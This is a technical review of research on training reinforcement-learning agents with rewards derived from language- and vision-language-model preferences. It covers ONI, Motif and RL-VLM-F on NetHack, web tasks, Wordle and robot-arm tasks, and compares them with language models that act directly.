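The language model labels observations far more slowly than the agent collects them. ONI ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on a separate A100 and labelled about 810,000 captions during a run of two billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours. That is about 12 captions a second, or one for every 2,500 steps. At that rate, labelling every observation would take more than five years.

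Zheng and colleagues therefore had to decide which captions to send. For simplicity, the versions of ONI that label single captions send the newest unlabelled caption first. This order suits an agent that keeps changing, because the newest captions come from its latest behaviour. A common caption also returns to the top of the queue each time it appears until it is labelled, whereas a caption that appeared only once may never be labelled.

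Early in the run, the reward model could overfit the few labels available, so the learner makes only a few updates each time new labels come in. Once 25,000 labels have arrived, which takes a little over half an hour at the average rate, it trains the reward model continuously.

Labelling during training has drawbacks. Connecting Motif's finished reward model to Sample Factory took only a few lines of code, while ONI needed new processes and queues. Each ONI run also needs its own labels and language-model server, whereas many Motif agents can share one set of labels.

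ONI's labels took much less GPU time than Motif's, but mostly for reasons unrelated to when the labelling happens. With an older V100 card in the server, ONI labelled up to about 400,000 captions per run, probably in about 20 hours. At the rates Klissarov and colleagues reported for V100 cards, the smallest Llama 2 would take about 130 hours to label 400,000 pairs. Zheng and colleagues used a newer model and, in two of their three methods, asked about one caption at a time. A staged pipeline could do the same. It could also divide the labelling among many graphics cards, so that work needing several days of GPU time would finish sooner.

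### Three ways to turn answers into rewards

Zheng and colleagues tried three rewards. They divided all three by the cube of the episodic count, as Motif does, so the formulas below omit that step.

The simplest reward uses a lookup table. The language model labels a caption *c* as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), and the table 𝓗 stores the answer:

$$r^{\text{int}}(o) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{H}(c) & \text{if } c \text{ is in the table} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

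A new caption gives no reward until its label arrives, even if the event is good. The table also can't apply its label for "You kill the newt!" to "You kill the jackal!"

A classifier can generalise in this way. It is a small network that learns from the same labels to estimate the probability that an observation is helpful. The agent gets a reward of 1 if this probability is above a threshold η, which Zheng and colleagues set to 0.5:

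$$r^{\text{int}}(o) = \mathbb{1}\big[P_\phi(y = 1 \mid o) > \eta\big]$$

Changing the threshold to 0.1 or 0.7, or using the probability itself as the reward, made little difference on the four tasks. This is probably because each caption has only one label, so the classifier learns to give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The ranking version uses Motif's prompt and loss. But ONI's dataset keeps growing, so it can't normalise the scores with a fixed mean and standard deviation as Motif does. ONI therefore uses a running mean μ and standard deviation σ over the agent's experience, and rewards only observations that score above the mean:

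$$z(o) = \frac{r_\phi(o) - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad r^{\text{int}}(o) = \mathbb{1}[z(o) > 0]\; z(o)$$

The reward for a message can therefore fall as the agent improves. If the agent sees good messages more often, the mean rises and each one brings less reward.

The table below compares the three rewards on a message's first appearance in an episode, using invented scores for the ranking version.

| Message | Lookup table | Classifier | Ranking |
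|---|---|---|---|
| "You find a hidden passage." (labelled helpful) | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| "You kill the jackal!" (new, but similar to messages labelled helpful) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| "It's solid stone." (labelled unhelpful) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To get labels for single captions, Zheng and colleagues rewrote Motif's prompt. The new prompt tells the language model to mark only extremely helpful messages as helpful, and to treat neutral or lukewarm ones as unhelpful. It also includes four worked examples. One explains that "You hear someone counting money." is extremely helpful because there must be gold nearby, which is the kind of connection Llama 2 had to make itself in Motif.

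### Results on NetHack

Zheng and colleagues trained five agents with each method on the score, level 3, level 4 and Oracle tasks. The classifier version matched Motif on every task except the Oracle. It still did well there, but hallucinated Oracles still counted as successes. The classifier had a small but consistent advantage over the lookup table. Ranking brought no significant gain over the classifier.

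Zheng and colleagues also trained agents with no extrinsic reward and measured experience level, dungeon level, gold collected and the number of locations explored. The classifier version beat Motif on three of the four measures. ONI produced its labels without any agent receiving the game score, although the prompt still advised the language model to favour agents that raise it. Recordings from agents trained on a dense reward are therefore unnecessary, at least early in NetHack, because labels for a beginner agent's few successes are enough for it to start improving.

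The evidence against freezing the reward model is weaker. Motif's reward model was frozen, and its agents did about as well as ONI's. Freezing probably did little harm on these tasks because they all take place early in the game, and Motif's recordings already contained most of the messages common there. Researchers could test this better on tasks deeper in the dungeon by freezing ONI's reward model halfway through training for some agents and continuing to update it for others.

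Continuous labelling also leaves some mistakes uncorrected. When ONI labels messages individually, it labels each one only once. If the language model wrongly marks a message as helpful, the lookup table rewards the agent for that message for the rest of the run. New labels mainly replace guesses about unfamiliar messages.

ONI's language model, unlike the people who judged clips for Christiano and colleagues, cannot detect when the agent is exploiting the reward. It receives only isolated captions, so a message from an agent stuck in a loop looks the same as one from an agent making progress.

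### Does the annotator need to compare?

Surprisingly, a simple label of helpful or unhelpful works about as well as the comparisons Motif uses, even though ranking can express more. The classifier gives the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds of them or a rare artifact, while a ranking model can score these events differently.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that this makes no visible difference because the agent sees so few of NetHack's messages early in the game. They expect ranking to help more when observations are more varied, but they haven't tested this.

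How few distinct messages the agents saw is also unclear. In one ranking experiment, the agent saw about 70,000. But ONI labelled about 810,000 captions in a run, even though it is meant to skip captions that already have labels. The agent in the ranking experiment failed to learn, so it may have seen fewer messages than a successful agent would. The language model may also have received several copies of a caption before returning the first label.

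The finer scores may be of little use, because they mostly reflect how consistently the annotator prefers a message rather than how valuable the event is.

The two methods also differed in more than the type of label. Only the single-label prompt included worked examples and a strict standard for what counts as helpful. Ranking produced fewer labels in the same time because each query covers two captions. The classifier takes only the message as input, while the ranking model is designed to take the game state as well. Five runs per method may also be too few to detect a moderate advantage for either.

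Ranking did have the practical advantage of being less sensitive to the weight of the intrinsic reward, and Zheng and colleagues used the same weight for it on all four tasks. The lookup table and the classifier worked better with a weight four or five times larger on the sparse-reward tasks than on the score task.

Robotics researchers have reached different conclusions about comparisons. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue for rating each piece of behaviour separately, on a scale such as "very bad" to "very good". Their annotator is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. They argue that a single preference carries little information, that comparing two clips roughly doubles the input, and that the model often produces a false difference between two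 equally bad clips. Their method significantly outperformed earlier methods for getting rewards from vision-language models, including one based on comparisons.

Ratings created a different problem during training. An untrained agent fails nearly all the time, so nearly all of its early ratings are "bad", and the reward model learned to predict "bad" for everything. Luu and colleagues fixed this by including examples of every rating in each training batch and giving rare ratings more weight. They note that comparisons suffer less from this imbalance, because one clip can still be preferred when both would get the same rating. ONI's classifier may also have suffered less because it labels each distinct caption only once, so thousands of bumps into walls with the same caption produce a single "unhelpful" label.

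Another option is to rank several observations at once. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rank groups of three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how close each was to completing the task. They trained the reward model with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of the group, then the best of the rest, and so on. A ranking of five images implies ten pairwise comparisons but takes only one query.

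On each of the three tasks, ranking with at least one group size matched or beat the pairwise methods in average success rate. This comparison favors ranking, because it counts the best of three group sizes on each task. The result suggests that pairs aren't essential, but not that larger groups are reliably better.

### Discarding labels and removing duplicates

Zheng and colleagues also tested how many labels ONI needs. On the Oracle task, they randomly discarded most of the language model's labels before storing them. When they kept only 1%, which left at most a few thousand labeled captions, the lookup table's performance fell sharply, but the classifier did about as well as before. The classifier can use the remaining labels to score similar captions whose labels were discarded, which the table cannot do.

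Using four V100 cards in the server instead of one roughly doubled the number of labels, but made no significant difference to any of the three methods on the score or Oracle task.

These results suggest that most of the 810,000 labels are redundant. Zheng and colleagues propose choosing the most informative captions instead of the newest ones. Some robotics researchers already select examples this way. *MAPL* (2026), a paper on legged robots, describes DAPPER, a system that uses active learning to choose what to have labelled, so that less annotation is needed.

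The redundancy also weakens the complaint that a staged pipeline is slow. At ONI's average rate, the language model could label 8,000 captions in about 12 minutes. If a well-chosen set of that size were enough, labelling before training would cause almost no delay, and ONI's main advantage would be that it needs no recordings.

The ranking version of ONI needs many copies of common messages. It forms each pair by drawing two messages at random from a list of those the agent has seen. The list normally includes every occurrence, so common messages are drawn often. When Zheng and colleagues kept only one copy of each distinct message, the agent failed to learn.

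They suspect that the language model then made too few comparisons involving the messages the agent sees most, such as the blank message. With 70,000 distinct messages on the list, only about one random pair in 35,000 includes the blank message, so even 350,000 pairs would include it only about ten times.

The episodic count soon reduces the blank message's reward to almost nothing, but a bad score for that message can still do a lot of harm, probably because it shifts the running mean. Most NetHack screens have no message, so the mean stays close to the blank message's score. If the reward model sets that score too high, useful messages can fall below the mean and earn nothing. If the score is too low, almost every message earns a reward.

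This would also explain why the lookup table and the classifier work with only one label per caption. Both give an unhelpful message a reward of 0 regardless of how other messages score, so neither needs a running mean, which could be inaccurate. The ranking version has to estimate a zero point from the agent's experience because comparisons don't set one.

### A baseline that matches words

Zheng and colleagues also compared ONI with the word-similarity reward that had nearly matched Motif, to see how much the language model contributes. This reward is a simplified form of ELLM, a method by Du and colleagues in which a language model suggests goals and the agent earns a reward for captions that resemble them. ELLM calls a language model for every observation, which is too slow for billions of steps.

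The simplified version uses one written goal *g* and a tool called FastText, which represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), with similar vectors for related words. Adding up the vectors of the words in a caption gives a vector *e*(*c*) for the whole caption, and the goal gets a vector *e*(*g*) in the same way. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, divided by the cube of the episodic count:

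$$r^{\text{int}}(o) = \frac{1}{N(c)^3} \cdot \frac{e(c) \cdot e(g)}{\lVert e(c) \rVert \, \lVert e(g) \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Zheng and colleagues also tried a network that turns whole sentences into vectors, but it cut the speed from 28,000 steps a second to 1,400, even when the program stored and reused the results.

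Word matching came close to ONI too, so they looked for goals it couldn't handle. They trained agents on two opposite goals, which they summarise as "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold". These summaries contain the same words in a different order, and adding up word vectors ignores order, so each message would get the same reward under either summary. The goals in the experiment were longer and didn't match word for word, but the two sets of agents still collected nearly the same amount of gold and killed nearly the same number of monsters.

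ONI's lookup table produced different behaviour for the two goals, with one set of agents concentrating on fighting and the other on gold. But Zheng and colleagues changed the labels of the worked examples in the prompt as well as the written goal, which gave the language model extra guidance. They labelled picking up five gold pieces as unhelpful in the fighting prompt, and killing a goblin as unhelpful in the gold prompt. A fairer comparison would change only the written goal. Judging by the scales of Zheng and colleagues' plots, ONI's gold collectors also seem to have gathered less gold than the word-matching agents.

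### Captions, knowledge and the first labels

ONI removes the need for recordings but still needs captions. Zheng and colleagues write that a captioning model could in principle supply them where an environment has none, but they tested ONI only on NetHack, which provides captions. Like Motif, ONI needs a language model with knowledge of the domain, since a model without it would produce equally poor answers whether queried before or during training.

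Labelling during training also means that the first observations come from an agent that can't yet do anything, a problem that a good set of recordings avoids. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran into this in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, with simulated robot arms on tasks such as pressing a button. They turned the positions of the gripper, the object and the target into text, and a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared short stretches of movement.

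Early in training, both stretches being compared usually failed. In one example, the gripper drifted upwards in the first and backwards in the second, and neither was clearly closer to success. Tu and colleagues call this query ambiguity. When they used the language model's answers unchanged, 58.2% of them agreed with the task's own reward, compared with 50% for guessing, and the agent performed poorly throughout training. Ambiguity is less of a problem in NetHack, because even a beginner gets messages that report obvious successes, such as killing a newt.

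To improve the labels, they first asked each question again with the two stretches in reverse order and discarded the pair if the answer was inconsistent, which raised agreement to 64.8%. Then they had the language model write an imaginary, better movement and added it to the training data as the winner. As the agent improved and produced more varied behaviour, agreement rose to 72.3%. The resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on labels computed from the task's reward, although they learned more slowly on some tasks.

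Tu and colleagues also tried keeping the inconsistent pairs as ties, but discarding them worked better. Motif and ONI's ranking version both count an unsure "None" as a tie, so discarding those pairs might improve their reward models too.

Before the first query, Tu and colleagues let the agent explore with a novelty reward so the language model would have more varied behaviour to compare. Katkuri and colleagues did the same, because otherwise the first images would have come from roughly a single attempt at the task. They acknowledge that this conflicts with their aim of training physical robots, since a robot may behave undesirably while it explores without feedback.

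Some systems make the agent wait while the language model answers. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the training loop stores each answer and reuses it when the same prompt comes up again, much like ONI's lookup table, but it waits for the answer to a new prompt before computing the reward for that step. This is simpler than ONI and works well enough when the same situations keep recurring. But in NetHack, the agent takes nearly 30,000 steps a second and the language model answers only about 12 questions a second, so frequent new messages would leave the agent waiting for most of the run.

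## Preferences against other uses of a language model in four domains

Motif, MaestroMotif and ONI were built for NetHack, which provides captions and has advice available online. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tested whether preferences also work outside NetHack, and whether they work better than other ways of using a language model. The study isn't fully independent of Motif, since Martin Klissarov was a lead author of both.

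### Web pages, words, dungeons and robot arms

The agent's actions become finer from the top of this table to the bottom:

| Domain | Task | What the language model receives | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWob-Hard | Five web tasks with low scores in earlier work, such as ticking the right boxes, counting shapes and playing tic-tac-toe | The page's HTML code | Type text or click on an element |
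| Wordle | Guess a hidden word from coloured clues | Guesses and clues as text | A word from a list of 200 |
| NetHack | Raise the game score | Text from the game | Single game commands |
| MetaWorld | Use a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, move a ball into a goal or sweep an object into a hole | Camera images | Small continuous movements |

One click can complete a whole step of a web task, whereas one movement of a robot arm achieves almost nothing by itself. HTML is also close to ordinary language, but no text describes the arm's movement.

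The annotator was Llama 3 for the three text domains and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, for MetaWorld. PaliGemma was prompted to answer whether each image satisfies the task, one image after the other, so the preference comes from two answers rather than a direct comparison.

The agents received only the reward derived from the language model, with none from the environment. Klissarov and colleagues ran each experiment with ten random seeds and used training settings from earlier work without tuning them.

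### The rivals

In the simplest alternative, the language model reads one observation and scores it directly from 0 to 5, with higher scores for more progress, and the agent receives that score as its reward.

The language model can also write the reward as code. For the drawer task, the program might compute

$$r = -\lVert p_{\text{gripper}} - p_{\text{handle}} \rVert + 10\,d$$

where the *p* terms are positions and *d* is how far the drawer has opened. This invented example rewards the arm first for reaching the handle and then for pulling it. The program costs almost nothing to run, but it needs the positions as numbers. Researchers call such named quantities symbolic features. A robot simulator can supply them easily, while a camera image contains only pixels. Where an environment had no symbolic features, Klissarov and colleagues constructed them with a method from earlier work.

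A third kind of reward measures how similar an observation is to a written goal. It uses the same cosine formula as the word-matching reward that Zheng and colleagues compared with ONI, but neural networks produce the vectors. The network is a sentence encoder for text and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, for MetaWorld.

The last alternative needs no reward because the language model chooses every action. Klissarov and colleagues used GPT-4o, a stronger model than either annotator. They gave it the task, the episode so far and examples of good play, and instructed it to reason step by step, look for problems in its plan and revise it. They allowed it only the environment's basic actions, because designing higher-level skills for each domain would have made the comparison harder to interpret.

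### Which rewards worked

Preferences were the only source of reward that worked in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well on the web tasks, where episodes are short and vary little, but fell far behind on NetHack. The embedding reward did worst overall.

Both NetHack results seem to conflict with ONI's, where Zheng and colleagues found that labeling messages as helpful or unhelpful worked about as well as comparing them, and that word matching came close to Motif. The experiments differ enough that both sets of results could be right. ONI's prompt for single messages contained much more guidance, whereas the direct-score prompt specifies only that the number should rise with progress. A model that gives almost every message a 3 provides a poor reward, even if it could have distinguished good messages from bad ones with a different prompt. Word matching also depended on the episodic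 count in ONI's experiments. If the competing methods in the four-domain study had no such count, its absence could explain much of the gap.

Reward as code depended heavily on what information the language model had. Klissarov and colleagues report these success rates on MetaWorld:

| Source of reward | Model | Extra help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, from images | GPT-4o | None | 0% |
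| Code, from images | GPT-4o | An expert demonstration | 79% (± 7) |
| Code, from the robot's own readings | Llama 3 70B | None | 0% |
| Code, from the robot's own readings | Llama 3 70B | Background knowledge of the environment | 10% (± 3) |
| Code, from the robot's own readings | GPT-4o | None | 5% (± 3) |
| Code, from the robot's own readings | GPT-4o | Background knowledge of the environment | 76% (± 6) |
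| Preferences, from images | PaliGemma | None listed | 72% (± 8) |

With a strong model and the right help, code did as well as preferences and may have done slightly better, but it hardly worked without that help. Code is therefore a serious alternative for somebody with a simulator and good documentation, and it avoids labelling thousands of pairs.

The 72% for preferences probably covers fewer than all three MetaWorld tasks or comes from a version of PaliGemma that Klissarov and colleagues had trained further, in which case preferences also had extra help. They report elsewhere that the unmodified PaliGemma reached only 15% on the sweeping task. For the three tasks to average 72% with that annotator, the other two would need an average success rate slightly above 100%.

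Klissarov and colleagues also compared preferences with rewards that people had designed for each domain. For MetaWorld, they used the further-trained annotator in this comparison. Agents trained on preferences averaged 89.93, and those trained on the human-designed rewards averaged 86.3. Klissarov and colleagues don't claim that preferences are better in general, since an expert can always add more knowledge to a reward by hand.

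In the peer-reviewed version of the study, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) add that asking the annotator to reason step by step before answering, as Motif does, made no statistically significant difference to the agents' performance. They cite research on 14 language models in which such reasoning helped mainly with mathematical and symbolic problems. If their own result holds generally, an annotator could answer with a single word, and labelling would take much less computation.

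### Why GPT-4o played poorly in three domains

GPT-4o matched the preference-trained agents on the web tasks but did badly in the other three domains. The comparison is uneven because those agents trained extensively in each environment, while GPT-4o had only a few examples to start with. Klissarov and colleagues therefore also trained a language model to act, using similar computing and experience, and found this significantly less efficient than learning a reward. Adding the learned reward to the acting model's prompt didn't significantly change its performance.

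Klissarov and colleagues suspected that the language model couldn't predict what its actions would do. To test this, they gave it an observation and an action, then asked it to tell the true next observation from a random one. In a second test, they gave it two successive observations and asked which of two actions had led from the first to the second. The model did relatively poorly on both tests, where guessing would be right half the time.

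The language model also had to write out the next observation in full. It succeeded 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% on Wordle and never on NetHack. These figures partly measure how predictable each environment is. A web page usually responds to a click in only one way, but the colours in Wordle depend on a word the player doesn't know, and a new NetHack screen can contain a monster or a room that nobody could have predicted. The two-choice tests are fairer, because a player who knows the rules can rule out most random alternatives.

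A short formula shows why poor predictions would hurt a player more than a judge. Ignoring any reward collected along the way, the best action in observation *o* is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{o'} p(o' \mid o, a)\, V(o')$$

Here *p* is the chance that action *a* leads to observation *o′*, and *V* is how good *o′* is. A language model needs to estimate both to choose actions, but only *V* to compare two observations. When the language model supplies the reward, the agent can try actions and learn their effects, which the language model doesn't predict well.

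Klissarov and colleagues say that poor knowledge of the dynamics doesn't account for GPT-4o's weak play on Wordle, so other factors must be at work there. A judge also needs some knowledge of the dynamics, because how good a situation is depends on what the agent can do next. For example, in Motif's experiments, Llama 2 favoured messages about armour, although the agent had no action for putting armour on.

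### Reward for the key and the door

Klissarov and colleagues investigated why preferences train agents so well, starting with a small grid world called DoorKey. The agent has to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal, and the environment gives a reward of 1 only at the goal.

The reward model's output, plotted at every step of one episode, marked picking up the key and opening the door as important steps. An agent trained on this reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent trained on the environment's reward.

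The choice of pairs contributes to this. Klissarov and colleagues drew observations at random from throughout each episode, so the annotator compared moments in the middle as well as at the end. If it had compared only final observations, its labels would have provided little information about a key or a door.

They then measured how strongly the learned reward correlated with the value functions of agents at different stages of training. The correlation was stronger for better-trained agents in Wordle, NetHack and MetaWorld. It was also stronger than the correlation between the learned reward and the environment's own reward. These measurements support Motif's account of anticipatory rewards, which had rested mostly on examples of high-scoring messages.

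The evidence is cleanest in Wordle, where Klissarov and colleagues wrote a near-optimal player as a program and estimated its value function by averaging the results of many games. The learned reward correlated almost perfectly with that value function. The correlation was weaker in NetHack and MetaWorld, no higher than about 0.6 and 0.8 respectively, judging by the plots. The value functions in those domains came from trained agents, which may be far from optimal even late in training.

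To explain why a reward like this speeds up learning, Klissarov and colleagues turn to earlier theory on heuristics, which are rough estimates of how good each state is. Given a heuristic *h*, one can replace the original reward and discount factor with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s')\big], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

where *s′* is the next state and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the problem is unchanged. A smaller λ makes the agent rely more on the heuristic and plan less far ahead. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, for example, the new discount factor is 0.891. A reward 50 steps away then counts for 0.003 of its size instead of 0.61, so the agent learns mainly from what happens in the next few steps, and the heuristic has to stand in for the distant future. The closer *h* is to the best possible value function, the less the agent loses by planning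 this way.

The agents in the four domains collected the learned score as a reward, so the theory is an analogy for what they did. One important difference is that an agent collecting a state's value at every step can earn more by staying in that state than by moving on, so it needs something like Motif's episodic count.

### Replacing the count with a prompt

Counting repeated observations is easy when a game prints short messages, but hard with camera images, which almost never repeat exactly. Klissarov and colleagues therefore tried removing the count in NetHack and having the annotator discourage repetition instead. They showed it pairs of observation sequences, so that loops would be visible, and told it to avoid sequences with repetitions. Agents trained this way performed about as well as those trained with the count.

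This worked only under two conditions, and performance collapsed when either was missing:

- The annotator had to label the agent's behaviour during training. Labels from a fixed dataset failed, probably because the policy kept changing.
- The reward model had to take earlier observations into account. One that scored only the current observation failed about as badly, since it had no way to tell a first visit from a tenth.

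The first condition is the clearest evidence so far against a frozen reward model. The comparison between Motif and ONI didn't settle whether freezing the model is worse, but both systems used the count to limit repetition. Without the count, the annotator has to recognise loops, and an agent that keeps learning will find loops that the old recordings don't contain. The error bound from the theory of heuristics similarly suggests keeping *h* up to date with data from the current policy.

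Other researchers may find the experiment hard to reproduce because the appendix lists the ordinary NetHack prompt for it, word for word, with no instruction about repetition.

A small demonstration suggests that a language model can recognise what is new. Klissarov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a 500-frame video of an agent exploring one room of a maze, followed by single frames from a second episode. The model correctly identified the frames from unvisited parts of the maze as new. A maze with clearly separate rooms is an easy case, though, and processing a long video for every judgement would take a lot of compute.

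### When the annotator doesn't know the domain

The 15% success rate on MetaWorld's sweeping task suggested that PaliGemma couldn't interpret the images. To check, Klissarov and colleagues measured its perplexity on captions of the images and got 16.03. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 16 means that PaliGemma's prediction of each piece of text was as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely options.

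GPT-4o wrote captions for images of the task, and PaliGemma was trained to predict the caption from the image. This training used no new preference labels and no examples of good actions. About 100 captioned images and a few passes through them were enough to greatly improve the agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences. PaliGemma did only slightly worse on standard tests of image understanding, and it did better on a test about diagrams.

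For comparison, they trained PaliGemma to control the arm directly by copying an expert. This also raised the success rate, but any significant gain came with a near-total loss of the model's earlier abilities. The copying version reused some of the model's rarest word tokens to represent movements. It also trained for 2,000 to 6,000 passes, compared with at most 10 for the captioning version, so much of the forgetting could come from the amount of training.

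Whether forgetting matters depends on what the model is for. A robot that only sweeps doesn't need to answer questions about diagrams, and Klissarov and colleagues accept that training the model to choose actions may be better if only task performance matters.

When the gap in a language model's knowledge is small, hints in the prompt can correct its preferences without further training. Klissarov and colleagues invented Eldrow, a version of Wordle in which the colours have different meanings. The annotator's preferences correlated very poorly with the optimal value function, apparently because it applied the usual rules. Its perplexity was 6.97 on the new rules, not far above the 5.06 on the normal ones. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the correlation.

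In both cases the annotator failed because it misread the situation, and somebody had to notice. Perplexity is a useful warning because it can be measured with only some sample captions or a description of the rules, without training an agent and watching it fail. But it isn't a complete check, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that an annotator can also give contradictory preferences or miss milestones when progress is subtle and gradual.

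### Language models that play directly in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4o, the acting model in this comparison, dates from 2024, and results from newer models partly differ. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* tested 14 newer language models on NetHack. GPT-5, the strongest of them, reached dungeon level 4 in only 3% of episodes when it chose single commands, as GPT-4o had to. It reached that level in 84% of episodes when it could instead call on 78 skills that people had written as code, such as "explore" or "fight".

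The original finding therefore still held for GPT-5 under the four-domain study's rules, which excluded skills to keep the comparison fair across domains. But skills turned out to be what GPT-5 lacked most. With hand-written skills, it reached the Gnomish Mines in 47% of episodes, almost the same as the 46% for MaestroMotif, which learns its skills from preferences. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but they suggest that both kinds of skills can take an agent about equally far in the early game.

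The newest models do much better. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports progress through NetHack on the BALROG benchmark's scale, which estimates how often human players who got as far went on to win. The best of five published episodes by GPT-6 Astra, the leading OpenAI model, reached 20.6%. The 14 models in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* averaged 0.69% with single commands and 1.98% with skills, although a best episode would be expected to score higher than an average.

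Fox and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 play as a coding agent, which can write and run programs between moves. They gave it a log of everything that had happened, and its best first episode reached 25.7%. Each agent then played the same dungeon five times. The agents' best episodes averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, and one agent reached 40.8%. Replaying a dungeon is much easier than ordinary NetHack because the log can contain a map of the levels.

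The explanation that language models don't understand what their actions do no longer fits these systems well. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and predicting what will happen next is one of the skills it tests. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard setup that let it carry notes forward, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its reasoning between requests. Fox and colleagues describe an agent that wrote its own simulator of these games, replayed its recorded actions through it and corrected a rule where the predicted boards were wrong. The agent could learn the dynamics directly this way, which GPT-4o had no chance to do.

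Progress is uneven across games. Epoch AI gave three frontier models from earlier in 2026 the rulebook for the card game Earthborne Rangers, encouraged them to take notes, and had them play up to 30 times. All three scored far below an expert human's 20 out of 21 points and showed very little sign of learning from repeated play.

The better arguments for a separate agent now concern cost and speed, since it is no longer safe to assume that language models can't play. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, an episode cost $4.35 on average with single commands and $0.59 with skills. At those prices, the roughly 10,000 episodes in Motif's recordings would cost about $43,500 with single commands or $5,900 with skills. A trained NetHack agent plays thousands of steps a second on a single graphics card. Speed is a stricter constraint for robots. Klissarov and colleagues note that large models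 need special techniques to reach even 50 actions a second, while a small network can answer much faster.

Annotators have improved as well, so a fair comparison today would use the same new model to play and, separately, to label observations for a small agent. Stronger annotators might add little in early NetHack, where Zheng and colleagues found an 8-billion-parameter model good enough, but they could help more on robot tasks like the one PaliGemma misinterpreted.

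The language model can also be the agent being trained. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* trained Qwen-3.5-4B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning, using the increase in game score as the reward. The average depth it reached rose from 1.17 to 1.54 with single commands and from 2.45 to 5.51 with skills. That training relied on a dense reward, as Motif's recordings did. On a task without one, a language model that learns by playing, like any other agent, still needs a reward, and preferences are one way to supply it.

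## Comparing images instead of captions

NetHack prints messages about events such as a door opening, but most environments don't. A robot simulator provides positions and camera images, and a real robot may provide little more than the images. To use Motif in these environments, someone first has to turn each observation into text, as Tu and colleagues did with the positions of a robot's gripper, the object and the target.

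Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) object in *RL-VLM-F* that the program writing these descriptions needs exact information about the environment's state, which may be hard to get. Some states are also hard to describe. The simulated cloth in their experiments, for example, is a grid of 40 by 40 points. "The cloth is partly folded" fits both a nearly perfect fold and a crumpled heap, while a list of all 1,600 positions would be accurate but almost impossible to judge. Whoever writes the captions has to decide in advance which details matter, and the annotator can't see any important ones they leave out. A mild form of this problem arose even in NetHack, where MaestroMotif had to add statistics to the messages.

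Wang and colleagues therefore compare images directly, without captions. As the annotator, they use a vision-language model that takes two images and a goal in words and picks the image closer to the goal. The robot experiments in the four-domain comparison also used image preferences, but RL-VLM-F started this line of work.

### How RL-VLM-F learns a reward from images

RL-VLM-F needs no recordings. The policy and the reward model both start untrained, and the system repeats four steps:

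1. The agent acts in the environment, and the program stores an image of every step.
2. The program draws random pairs from all the stored images and asks the annotator about each pair.
3. The reward model trains on the labels collected so far.
4. The program recalculates the reward for every stored step, and the agent continues training.

The fourth step is necessary because the agent learns with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience. Without the recalculation, the agent would train on a mixture of rewards from different versions of the reward model.

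On the robot tasks, the program submits 40 pairs for comparison after every 4,000 steps, up to 20,000 pairs in total. That is one pair for every 100 steps, whereas ONI labelled one caption for every 2,500.

The annotator answers in two stages. It first describes each image and says whether they differ in terms of achieving the goal. A second query repeats these questions with the annotator's own response and asks for 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, or −1 if the response is uncertain or reports no difference. Only the goal in the prompts, such as "to open the drawer", changes between tasks. With a single query, the agents did worse on three of the four tasks tested. That query asked for a one-line reply, so the annotator may have skipped the analysis.

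The reward model takes an image and, as in Motif, learns with the Bradley–Terry formula. Unlike Motif, RL-VLM-F discards pairs labelled −1 instead of treating them as ties, and it keeps every score between −1 and 1. Two scores can therefore differ by at most 2, so the predicted probability of a preference never exceeds 0.88, and one wrong label produces a loss of at most 2.13.

RL-VLM-F has no episodic count either, but it has less need of one than Motif. The goal in these tasks is usually a state, such as an open drawer, so an agent that stays in that state to collect the high score is doing what the designer wants.

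### Results on seven tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, three MetaWorld tasks (drawer, ball and sweeping), folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it. They used Gemini Pro as the annotator for every task except cloth folding, where it did poorly and they used GPT-4V instead.

The researchers compared RL-VLM-F with agents that received other rewards based on images and a written goal. One reward was learned from scores between 0 and 1 that the same vision-language model gave each image. Others measured the similarity between the image and the goal with CLIP or a comparable model. RL-VLM-F did best on all seven tasks, averaged over five runs. Agents trained with the similarity rewards solved only the pole task. Direct scoring failed on the drawer task because the learned reward was zero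 throughout. This probably happened because nearly all the scores during training were 0.

Wang and colleagues also trained agents on preferences computed from each environment's own reward function. RL-VLM-F matched or beat these agents on every task except folding the cloth, where a quota limited it to 500 pairs. It did better on the sweeping task, possibly because the environment's reward function also rewards the arm for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

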